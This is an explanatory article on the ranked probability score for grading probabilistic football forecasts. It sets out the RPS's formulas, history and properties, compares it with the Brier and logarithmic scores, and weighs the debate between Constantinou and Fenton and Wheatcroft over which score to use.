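# The Ranked Probability Score and Its Use in Football Match Prediction

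## Forecasting a football match in probabilities, and scoring the forecast

The ranked probability score (RPS) is a formula for grading forecasts that assign probabilities to ordered outcomes. The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969. Football researchers took it up much later, largely because of *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), a short paper by the computer scientists Constantinou and Fenton. They argued that every score used in earlier football studies was inadequate because none took account of the order of home win, draw and away win. The RPS does take account of it, and has since become perhaps the most widely used score for football forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, thinks this was a mistake and recommends an older score that ignores the order.

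### Three probabilities for one match

A probabilistic forecast of a football match consists of three numbers that add up to 1: the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, in that order. For example, the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) means a 60% chance of a home win, a 30% chance of a draw and a 10% chance of an away win. Such forecasts come from statistical models of goals, team ratings, machine learning and human judgement.

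Probability forecasts can also be calculated from bookmakers' odds. Decimal odds are the multiple of the stake that a winning bet returns, so a winning £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20. If a result has probability p and the odds on it are O, a £1 bet returns p × O pounds on average. The bet is fair when that average is £1, which happens when p = 1/O. The inverse of the odds is therefore the natural first guess at the probability. It is usually called the odds-implied probability, the term used in *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020).

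Suppose the odds are 1.89 on the home win, 3.13 on the draw and 5 on the away win. Their inverses are 0.529, 0.319 and 0.200, which add up to 1.049. Exactly one of the three results must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The extra 0.049 is the bookmaker's margin, or overround. A bettor who staked 52.9p, 31.9p and 20p on the three results would pay about £1.05 in total and get back £1 whatever happened.

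The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each inverse by the total. That gives about (0.505, 0.305, 0.191), which sums to 1 apart from rounding. Wheatcroft converts odds this way. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) calls the method basic normalisation and uses it alongside a procedure by the economist Hyun Song Shin. Shin's model treats part of the margin as the bookmaker's protection against bettors with inside information, and in effect removes proportionally more from the less likely results. For the odds above, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point on any result.

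The conversion matters because bookmaker-implied probabilities are the standard benchmark for other forecasts. Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024), in their survey *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, describe them as a baseline that has proven difficult to beat.

### What counting correct picks leaves out

The obvious way to grade a forecaster is to measure the proportion of matches that end in the result they rated most probable. Machine learning researchers call this proportion "accuracy" and still report it often. Bunker and colleagues report that most studies of three-way football results achieve accuracies between 45% and 55%.

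This count of correct picks ignores most of the information in a forecast. Constantinou and Fenton compare the forecasts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for a match that the home side wins. Both get one correct pick, although the first gave the home win a much higher probability. The count can also separate forecasts that are almost identical. After a home win, (0.38, 0.25, 0.37) counts as right and (0.37, 0.25, 0.38) counts as wrong.

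Counting correct picks works worst for draws. They are common in football, but a draw is almost never the most probable result of a particular match, since one side is usually at least a slight favourite. The count therefore hardly ever reflects a forecaster's useful ability to tell a 20% chance of a draw from a 32% chance.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast with a number, based on the actual result. To compare two forecasters, we average each one's scores over the same matches. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the literature differs on whether higher or lower scores are better, and that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, so lower is better. The scores below follow that convention.

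Glenn Brier proposed the first of the two classic rules in 1950. To apply it to a football match, write the result as three numbers, with 1 for what happened and 0 for the rest, so that a home win is (1, 0, 0). The three-way Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and result:

Brier = (pH − oH)² + (pD − oD)² + (pA − oA)²

Here pH, pD and pA are the forecast probabilities, and oH, oD and oA are 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other two. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast, which gives probability 1 to a result that did not occur, scores 2. Published values are not always comparable, because some authors divide the sum by the number of outcomes and some reverse its sign.

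The logarithmic score, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, uses only one of the three probabilities. If p is the probability that the forecast gave to the result that occurred, the score is −log₂ p. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the two rules give:

| Result | Squared errors (home, draw, away) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
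| Draw | 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| Away win | 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81 | 1.26 | 3.32 |

A forecast made with no knowledge of the match, giving each result a probability of one third, is a useful baseline. It has a Brier score of 0.67 and a logarithmic score of 1.58 whatever the result. The forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) does better than this baseline if the home side wins but worse if the match is drawn, even though it gave the draw a 30% probability.

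With logarithms to base 2, the unit of the logarithmic score is the bit. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, Roulston and Smith (2002) describe two people who hold the same forecast and agree on a code for reporting the result. The code is chosen to keep messages as short as possible on average, so likely results get short codewords and unlikely results get long ones. The logarithmic score is the length of the codeword for the actual result. Roulston and Smith call it ignorance, because it measures how much the person with the forecast still had to be told. Halving the probability of a result adds one bit to its score, so the draw in the table (0.3) scores exactly one bit more than the home win (0.6).

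The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme mistakes differently. If the forecast is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the away side wins, the Brier score is 1.82, which is bad but finite. The logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good the other forecasts are. Roulston and Smith regard this as a fair warning against treating improbable results as impossible, and advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities.

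Football papers have also reported the logarithmic score under several names. *Evaluating the Predictive Accuracy of Association Football Forecasting Systems*, an earlier report by Constantinou and Fenton, lists information loss, log-likelihood and the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results as separate measures. All three always rank forecasters in the same order over a given set of matches, because changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the score, and the geometric mean is 2 raised to the power of minus the average score in bits.

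### Properties of scoring rules

Brier wanted a scoring rule under which forecasters could not expect to gain by announcing probabilities other than the ones they believed. Such a rule is now called proper. The expected score of a forecast is its average score over the possible results, weighted by their true probabilities. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

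Suppose each of ten matches has true probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a home win, draw and away win, and the results match these proportions exactly, with six home wins, three draws and one away win. An honest forecaster states the true probabilities every time, while an overconfident one states (0.8, 0.15, 0.05).

| Measure, averaged over the ten matches | Honest | Overconfident | Which looks better |
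|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct picks (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Probability given to the actual result (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.53 | Overconfident |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.540 | 0.605 | Honest |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.45 | Honest |

The share of correct picks is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A forecaster who reports honest probabilities gets the best expected score, but so does one who exaggerates them without changing the favourite. The plain average of the probabilities given to the actual results, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, is not proper at all, because a forecaster does best by always giving the favourite 100%. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the RPS are all strictly proper.

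Strict propriety concerns average scores. In each of the six home wins, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.065 against 0.26, and loses that advantage only when the draws and away wins are included.

Strict propriety also does not settle which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and real football forecasts are all imperfect. Roulston and Smith give an example with a single event that happens a quarter of the time. Model A puts its probability at 0.05 and model B at 0.475. The simple Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared error of the one probability, and on it A has the better expected score, 0.228 against 0.238. B has the better expected logarithmic score, 0.97 bits against 1.14, because that score heavily penalizes A's low probability each time the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data, so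 the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for.

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability given to the result that occurred. Suppose the home side wins and the forecasts were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The logarithmic score is local, so it is 0.74 for both. The Brier score is not local, and gives 0.26 to the first and 0.24 to the second, because squaring penalizes errors of 0.3 and 0.1 more than two errors of 0.2. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only rule that is both local and proper.

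A scoring rule is sensitive to distance if it gives more credit to probability placed on outcomes near the true one than on outcomes far from it. This makes sense for ordinal outcomes, which have a natural order, but not for nominal outcomes, which are only labels. Constantinou and Fenton illustrate the difference with temperatures and lottery numbers. If tomorrow's temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, a forecast of 9 was closer than a forecast of 49, but if the winning lottery number is 10, a prediction of 9 is no closer than one of 49.

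Football results have an order, as temperatures do. When the home side leads by one goal, one away goal makes the match a draw and a second makes it an away win. Wheatcroft agrees with Constantinou and Fenton that the draw lies between the other two results, but they disagree about whether a score should take this order into account. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a home win, draw and away win, another gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and the home side wins. Both forecasts get a Brier score of 0.26 and a logarithmic score of 0.74, although the first put most of the remaining probability on the draw, which is closer to a home win, and the second put most of it on an away win.

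## How the ranked probability score is calculated

The RPS can give different scores to two forecasts that the Brier and logarithmic scores rate equally. When the home side wins, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.085 and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.125, so the forecast with 30% on the draw is better because a lower score is better. The scores differ because the RPS compares running totals of the probabilities, added up in the order home win, draw, away win, instead of comparing each probability separately.

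### The general formula

Suppose an event has r possible outcomes in a fixed order. A forecast gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ. The result is a row of numbers o₁, o₂, …, oᵣ, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. Constantinou and Fenton use this definition:

RPS = 1/(r − 1) × Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, r − 1

Here Pᵢ = p₁ + … + pᵢ is the total probability of the first i outcomes, and Oᵢ = o₁ + … + oᵢ is the corresponding total for the result. Oᵢ is 0 before the outcome that occurred and 1 from that outcome onwards.

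Take the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for a match that ends in a draw:

1. Accumulate the forecast. The running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.
2. Accumulate the result. A draw is (0, 1, 0), so the running totals are 0, 1 and 1.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, which gives 0.6, −0.1 and 0. The last difference is always 0, because both rows add up to 1, and so the sum stops at r − 1.
4. Square the differences: 0.36 and 0.01.
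5. Add the squares: 0.37.
6. Divide by r − 1, which is 2 for football: 0.185.

The same steps for all three results give:

| Result | Running totals of the result | Differences | Sum of squares | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1, 1 | −0.4, −0.1 | 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 | 0.085 |
| Draw | 0, 1 | 0.6, −0.1 | 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37 | 0.185 |
| Away win | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17 | 0.585 |

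The score is the same whether the probabilities are added up from the home win or the away win, as long as the draw is in the middle. Some data files list the results as home, away, draw, and a program that adds up the probabilities in that order gives this forecast a score of 0.225 after an away win instead of the correct 0.585.

The score runs from 0 to 1. A forecast that gives one outcome 100% scores the number of steps between that outcome and the actual one, divided by r − 1, where r is the number of possible outcomes. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), a study of Japanese forecasts, gives the derivation. The running total of the forecast probabilities jumps from 0 to 1 at the predicted outcome, and the running total for the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. The two totals differ by 1 between the jumps and are equal everywhere else. A forecast that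 gives a home win 100% therefore scores 0 if the home side wins, 0.5 if the match is a draw and 1 if the away side wins. The three-way Brier score for the same forecast is 2 for either a draw or an away win.

### The short form for football

With three outcomes the sum has only two terms, and both are simple. The first running total contains only the home win, so its term is (pH − oH)². The next running total covers the home win and the draw together, and its term is the squared difference between pH + pD and oH + oD. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, pH + pD equals 1 − pA. In the same way, oH + oD equals 1 − oA. The difference is therefore −(pA − oA), and squaring removes the minus sign. This leaves:

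RPS = ½[(pH − oH)² + (pA − oA)²]

For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a draw, the score is half of 0.6² + 0.1², or 0.185 as before. The draw probability no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the score indirectly, because a forecaster can raise it only by lowering one or both of the other probabilities.

The two squared errors in the short form are the Brier scores of two yes-or-no forecasts, one about whether the home side wins and the other about whether the away side wins. The RPS is their average. With r ordered outcomes, the RPS averages the Brier scores of r − 1 yes-or-no forecasts, each about whether the result is among the outcomes up to a given position in the order. If there are only two outcomes, there is one such forecast, and the RPS is the squared error of a single probability. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*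 (2026) deals with this case, since one of the two teams always wins in the video game it studies.

A few values are worth having at hand when reading published scores:

| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of a home win (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certain of a draw (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One third each | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.278 |

A forecast that gives each result a probability of one third is often called the uniform forecast. Its Brier score is the same for every result, but its RPS is 5/18, or 0.278, for a win by either side and 1/9, or 0.111, for a draw. Its average RPS over a season therefore depends on the share of matches that are drawn. With 25% draws, the average is 0.75 × 0.278 + 0.25 × 0.111 = 0.236, and with 30% it is 0.228. This makes average RPS values from different leagues hard to compare, even when the forecasts are equally uninformed.

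### How it relates to the Brier score

The short form shows that the squared errors for the home win and the away win together make up twice the RPS. The three-way Brier score adds the squared error for the draw. So:

Three-way Brier score = 2 × RPS + (pD − oD)²

The next table breaks down four forecasts for a match that the home side wins. The last two come from a hypothetical match in Constantinou and Fenton.

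| Forecast | 2 × RPS | Squared error on the draw | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.260 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.2525 | 0.2025 | 0.455 |
| (0.55, 0.1, 0.35) | 0.325 | 0.010 | 0.335 |

In the top pair, the forecast with more probability on the draw has the better RPS. The Brier scores are equal because that forecast loses exactly as much on the draw term as it gains on the others. In the bottom pair, the forecast with more probability on the draw loses more on that term than it gains on the others, so the Brier score favours (0.55, 0.1, 0.35), while the RPS favours (0.5, 0.45, 0.05).

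If two forecasts give the draw the same probability, their squared errors on the draw are equal whatever the result, so the gap between their Brier scores is exactly twice the gap between their RPS values. For example, after a home win, the forecasts (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.25, 0.3) have Brier scores of 0.375 and 0.455, a gap of 0.08, and RPS values of 0.156 and 0.196, a gap of 0.04. The two scores therefore rank such forecasts the same way in every match. They also rank two forecasters the same way over a season if both give the draw the same probability in each match.

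The identity holds when the Brier score is a plain sum. Roulston and Smith divide that sum by the number of outcomes, so their score must first be multiplied by three. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) defines the Brier score as half the sum, so that score must be doubled.

### Where the formula came from

Epstein published the score in 1969 in a note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*, *A Scoring System for Probability Forecasts of Ranked Categories*. He meant it for forecasts of quantities such as temperature, divided into a few ranges. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Epstein derived it from decision theory, starting from the costs and losses of people who act on a forecast.

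His formula looks quite different from the modern one, and it is a reward, with 1 for the best possible forecast and 0 for the worst. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) reproduces it. With Pᵢ for the running totals and j for the position of the outcome that occurred, it reads:

S = 3/2 − 1/(2(r − 1)) × Σ [Pᵢ² + (1 − Pᵢ)²] − 1/(r − 1) × Σ |i − j| pᵢ

The middle sum covers positions 1 to r − 1. The last sum covers all r outcomes and is the average distance, in steps, between the forecast and the result. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a home win, the middle sum is 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34, and a quarter of it is 0.335. The last sum is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and half of it is 0.25. The reward is 1.5 − 0.335 − 0.25 = 0.915, which is 1 minus the modern score of 0.085.

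The two formulas always match in this way. The step that proves it appears in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026). Imagine picking an outcome at random with the forecast's own probabilities. The number of steps between this outcome and the actual one is the number of positions at which their running totals differ. At position i, the running total of the random outcome is 1 with probability Pᵢ and 0 otherwise. Its average squared difference from Oᵢ is therefore its variance, Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), plus (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)². Adding up over the positions gives:

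Average distance = Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) + Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)²

In the example this is 0.5 = 0.33 + 0.17. Since Pᵢ² + (1 − Pᵢ)² equals 1 − 2Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), the variance terms in Epstein's formula cancel, leaving S = 1 − RPS.

Allan Murphy analysed and simplified the score in several papers between 1969 and 1971. Constantinou and Fenton credit his 1969 paper with showing that the score is strictly proper, and his 1970 paper with showing that it is sensitive to distance. The 1970 paper also compared the RPS with the Brier score. Wheatcroft reports that Murphy recommended using the RPS at least alongside the Brier score when the outcomes have an order.

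The score spread through meteorology with ensemble forecasting, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014), the abstract of a conference talk on the score's history. In an ensemble forecast, a weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and turns the spread of the runs into probabilities. Constantinou and Fenton mention a bias against small ensembles, and its size for a football model that simulates each match can be calculated from the short form. If the model's exact probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a modeller estimates them from ten simulations, random error adds ½(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.0165 to the RPS on average. With 10,000 simulations the addition is negligible.

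### Other versions of the formula

Meteorologists often leave out the division by r − 1, which doubles every three-outcome score. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) does this for forecasts of below-normal, near-normal and above-normal weather. Without the division, the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.17, 0.37 or 1.17 if the first, second or third outcome occurs. The uniform forecast scores 0.556 if either outer category occurs and 0.222 if the middle one does, and the worst possible score is 2. In general the worst score is one less than the number of categories, as in *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026), on forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle. That paper also sums over all the categories instead of stopping one short, which doesn't change the score because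 the last term is always 0.

Leaving out the division doesn't change how forecasters rank, but it can make a good forecaster look bad next to figures from a paper that includes it. An average of 0.40 without the division is equivalent to 0.20 with it. Both weather papers avoid this problem by also reporting a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average RPS to that of a reference forecast. If a football forecaster averages 0.20 and the uniform forecast averages 0.236, the skill score is 1 − 0.20/0.236, or about 15%. Without the division, both averages double and the skill score stays the same.

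The general formula also allows more than three outcomes. A forecast of goal difference could use five: a home win by two or more, a home win by one, a draw, an away win by one, and an away win by two or more. Suppose the forecast is (0.35, 0.25, 0.3, 0.07, 0.03), which adds up to the three-way forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The running totals are 0.35, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.97. If the home side wins by one, the squared differences are 0.1225, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.0009, and the score is a quarter of their sum, 0.073. If it wins by more, the first square becomes 0.4225 and the score is 0.148. The three-way RPS is 0.085 in both cases. Scores with different numbers of outcomes are not comparable, although they all range from 0 to 1.

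If the scale has no natural end, there is no r to divide by. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers this case. It takes the squared difference between the forecast's running total and the result's running total at every point on the scale and integrates it over the whole scale. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, training material for weather forecasters, presents the RPS as its discrete counterpart. An equivalent formula appears in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a software package:

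CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual value, X and X′ are two values picked independently from the forecast, and E means the average. The undivided RPS has the same form, with distances counted in steps between outcomes. For goal differences, the CRPS is measured in goals. If a forecaster is certain that the home side will win by one and it wins by three, the two picks are always identical, so the second term is zero and the score is 2 goals.

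### A misprint

The 2019 preprint of Wheatcroft's paper contains an error in the definition. Its formula squares each difference pⱼ − oⱼ before accumulating, instead of after. For football this gives 2(pH − oH)² + (pD − oD)². The forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then scores 0.41 for a home win, 1.21 for a draw and 0.81 for an away win, so the draw gets a worse score than the away win although the forecast gave it three times the probability. After a home win, the formula also gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) a better score, 0.33, which is the opposite of sensitivity to distance.

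Wheatcroft evidently used the correct formula to get the preprint's results. He compares a forecast A, (0.57, 0.33, 0.1), with a forecast B, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), under a large number of possible true probabilities. He finds none for which A has the better expected logarithmic score while B has the better expected RPS and Brier score. This is true with the correct RPS formula but false with the misprinted one, for example when the true probabilities are (0.70, 0.22, 0.08). The misprint therefore affects readers who copy the formula into their own code, but not the paper's argument. Wheatcroft reaches the same conclusion about the three scores in the journal version, published in 2021.

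## Why probability near the true result earns credit

Suppose a forecaster gives the home side a 60% chance and the home side wins. In the short form of the RPS, ½[(pH − oH)² + (pA − oA)²], the home-win term is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, however the forecaster divided the other 40%. The away-win term is pA², so moving probability from the away win to the draw improves the score.

| Forecast, home side wins | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
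|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 0.160 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.085 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.080 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The Brier score is best when the 40% is split evenly between the draw and the away win, and the logarithmic score never changes. The RPS decreases down the column, but by less each time. Moving the first ten percentage points from the away win to the draw lowers it by 0.035 and moving the last ten lowers it by 0.005, because the RPS squares the away-win probability.

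The same applies to an away win, with home and away swapped. A draw is different because the home win and the away win are both one step from it. The score after a draw is ½(pH² + pA²), which for a given draw probability is lowest, and so best, when the other two probabilities are equal. The forecast (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) therefore scores 0.1225, while (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.185. This difference comes from the squaring, not from distance, and the Brier score also favours the first forecast.

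Staël von Holstein formally defined sensitivity to distance in 1970. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), a paper on rewarding peer reviewers, restates the definition using running totals of probability. One forecast is more distant from the result than another if moving probability towards the result turns the first into the second. When the result is a home win, the more distant forecast has a lower probability for the home win, for the home win and draw combined, or for both, and a higher probability for neither. A scoring rule is sensitive to distance if it always gives the more distant forecast a worse score. The RPS is sensitive to distance because making a forecast more distant increases at least one of its two squared errors and decreases neither.

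The definition leaves many pairs of forecasts unranked. After a home win, (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) puts less probability on the home win than (0.55, 0.1, 0.35) but more on the home win and draw together, so neither is more distant than the other. Two rules can both be sensitive to distance and still rank such a pair differently.

### Two questions about the home side

The RPS is the average of two Brier scores, one for whether the home side wins and one for whether it avoids defeat. After a home win, both events have happened. The forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gave them probabilities of 60% and 90%, while (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) gave them 60% and 70%. Probability on the draw earns credit because it counts towards the home side avoiding defeat.

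This matters to people who act on forecasts, and Epstein began with them. *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* also traces the score to utility theory. A simple utility argument shows why the score contains squared errors.

Pubs near a football ground must decide whether to hire extra staff for a match. The staff cost a pub C, and if the home side wins and the pub is short of staff, it loses trade worth L. The pub should hire if the probability of a home win is above C/L, so one that would pay £30 to protect £100 of trade should hire above 30%. Suppose that the pubs' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that they all use a forecast of 60%. The cost counted for each pub is the part it would have avoided by knowing the result, as a fraction of L.

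If the home side wins, the pubs with ratios above 0.6 should have hired staff but didn't. A pub with a ratio of 0.8 lost 1 when staff would have cost 0.8, so following the forecast cost it an extra 0.2. Averaged over all the pubs, including those that correctly hired, the avoidable cost is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. If the home side fails to win, the pubs with ratios below 0.6 have hired for nothing, and the average avoidable cost is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Both figures are half the squared error of the forecast.

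A second group of pubs fills up unless the home side loses. With the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a home win, their average avoidable cost is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Together the two groups lose 0.085, which equals the RPS. With the forecast (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the same result, the second group loses 0.045 and the total is 0.125, again equal to the RPS.

The argument depends on which users are counted. The RPS suits those who need to know whether the home side will win or whether it will avoid defeat. Adding a third group, which cares only whether the match is a draw, makes the total half the three-way Brier score. Football has many users in this third group, since the draw is one of the three standard bets.

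The even spread of ratios is also an assumption. If each ratio c instead has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so that ratios near 0 and 1 count for much more, the same calculation gives the logarithmic score of each yes-or-no forecast. The cost argument alone therefore supports scoring both cumulative questions, but it doesn't require squared error.

### Five benchmark matches

Constantinou and Fenton based their argument on the game itself and on five hypothetical matches, rather than on costs. They pointed out that a single goal separates a narrow home win from a draw. For each hypothetical match, they gave two forecasts and a result, and said which forecast a good scoring rule should rank first. They then used these examples to test the rules they had found in nine earlier football studies.

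The forecasts for the last two matches differ between versions of the paper. The table below uses the August 2011 manuscript. Wheatcroft, citing the 2012 journal article, gives (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) against (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) for match 4 and (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) against (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for match 5. In each cell, the score of the forecast that Constantinou and Fenton favour comes first.

| Match | Result | Favoured forecast | Other forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | RPS |
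|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home win | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.15 | 0 / 0.005 |
| 2 | Home win | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.06 / 0.375 | 0.32 / 1 | 0.025 / 0.156 |
| 3 | Draw | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.735 / 0.86 | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.1225 / 0.185 |
| 4 | Home win | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.085 / 0.125 |
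| 5 | Home win | (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.1, 0.35) | 0.455 / 0.335 | 1 / 0.86 | 0.126 / 0.1625 |

Their reasons for the first two matches are uncontroversial in forecast scoring. A forecast that was certain of the actual result should score best, and one that gave it 80% should beat one that gave it 50%. In match 3 both forecasts gave the draw 30%, but Constantinou and Fenton think equal chances for the two sides point to a draw and a strong home favourite does not. In match 4 the forecasts differ only in how they divide 40% between the draw and the away win, and Constantinou and Fenton consider the one with more on the draw "more indicative of a home win".

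The RPS is the only rule in the table that agrees with Constantinou and Fenton in every match. The logarithmic score ties the two forecasts in matches 3 and 4, the Brier score ties them in match 4, and both rank them the other way round in match 5. Counting correct picks ties them in all five matches. Constantinou and Fenton do not present the RPS as the only valid rule.

Constantinou and Fenton call match 5 the most controversial, since their favoured forecast gave less probability to the home win that occurred. They defend their choice with a lay bet, which is a bet against a result. A gambler who is confident that the home side will not lose bets against the away win, and wins the bet if the match is a home win or a draw. Suppose two bookmakers each offer fair odds from one of the forecasts. The first uses the favoured forecast, which gives this bet a 95% chance, and returns £10.53 on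 a winning £10 stake. The second uses the other forecast, which gives it a 65% chance, and returns £15.38, so the first loses less. On an ordinary £10 bet on the home win, however, the first would return £20 and the second £18.18, so the second loses less.

In matches 1, 2 and 4, the other forecast is more distant in Staël von Holstein's sense, so every rule that is sensitive to distance must agree with Constantinou and Fenton. In matches 3 and 5, neither forecast is more distant, so such rules can disagree. For example, a version of the RPS that counts the home-win question three times as heavily as the avoid-defeat question is still strictly proper and sensitive to distance. In match 5, however, its weighted sums are 0.7525 for the favoured forecast and 0.73 for the other, so the other forecast now scores better. Someone could therefore accept everything that Constantinou and Fenton say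 about the order of results and still disagree with them about match 5. Only match 4 tests sensitivity to distance in a way that the Brier score fails, and the answer counted as right there assumes that a rule should be sensitive to distance.

### Wheatcroft's replies

Wheatcroft thinks the whole exercise is flawed because one result cannot show which of two forecasts was better. In match 1, if the true probabilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0), the forecast (0.9, 0.1, 0) was perfect and the forecast of a certain home win was overconfident, but the overconfident forecast would look better nine times in ten.

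On average, the RPS favours the perfect forecast over the overconfident one. After a home win, the perfect forecast scores 0.005 and the overconfident one scores 0. After a draw, they score 0.405 and 0.5. Weighted by the true probabilities, the averages are 0.045 for the perfect forecast and 0.05 for the overconfident one. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and Wheatcroft's answer to which forecast is better after one match is "it depends".

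I think this reply is a valid objection to the benchmarks but not to the RPS. Every scoring rule has to score single matches, and the logarithmic score also ranks the overconfident forecast first in match 1.

 What the reply removes is the idea that five invented results can show which rule is right.

Wheatcroft's second reply is that he would score the yes-or-no forecast behind a lay bet separately. A gambler who bets against an away win needs only the probability that the home side avoids defeat. A forecaster might be poor at telling home wins from draws but good at judging away wins. In match 5, the favoured forecast has the lower squared error on avoiding defeat (0.0025 against 0.1225) but the higher one on the home win (0.25 against 0.2025). Separate scores would show the gambler both differences, whereas the RPS averages them.

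Wheatcroft also objects that "more indicative of a home win" is arbitrary, because a small change to match 5 reverses the RPS ranking. In his version the favoured forecast is (0.57, 0.33, 0.1), and he lowers the draw to 0.3 and raises the away win to 0.23. Those probabilities add up to 1.10, so 0.23 must be a slip for 0.13. With (0.57, 0.3, 0.13) the RPS is 0.1009, slightly worse than the 0.1000 of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the ranking does reverse.

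This objection depends heavily on the version of the match. With Wheatcroft's figures, the two forecasts score almost the same, 0.0975 and 0.1000, and moving 2.3 percentage points from the draw to the away win in the better forecast is enough to reverse their ranking. With the 2011 figures, the scores are 0.126 and 0.1625, and reversing the ranking takes more than 22 points. Any rule that trades one error against another has such a tipping point, so this is a weak argument against the RPS.

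Wheatcroft's best example from match 5 is a match that the home side is certain to win. The forecast (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) still gets a better RPS than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although it assigns less probability to the home win and more to an impossible draw. Wheatcroft regards this as a weakness, and he is right for a user who bets on home wins. But the first forecast is more accurate for a user who needs to know whether the home side will avoid defeat, since the true probability is 100% and the two forecasts put it at 90% and 80%.

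### Should results that did not happen count?

These replies reflect a more general view that a forecast should be judged only on the probability it gave to the result that occurred. Wheatcroft cites the statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that scientists' conclusions should be judged only by how much probability they gave to a narrow range around the truth. Scoring rules that follow this view are called local, and for three or more outcomes the only proper local rule is the logarithmic score.

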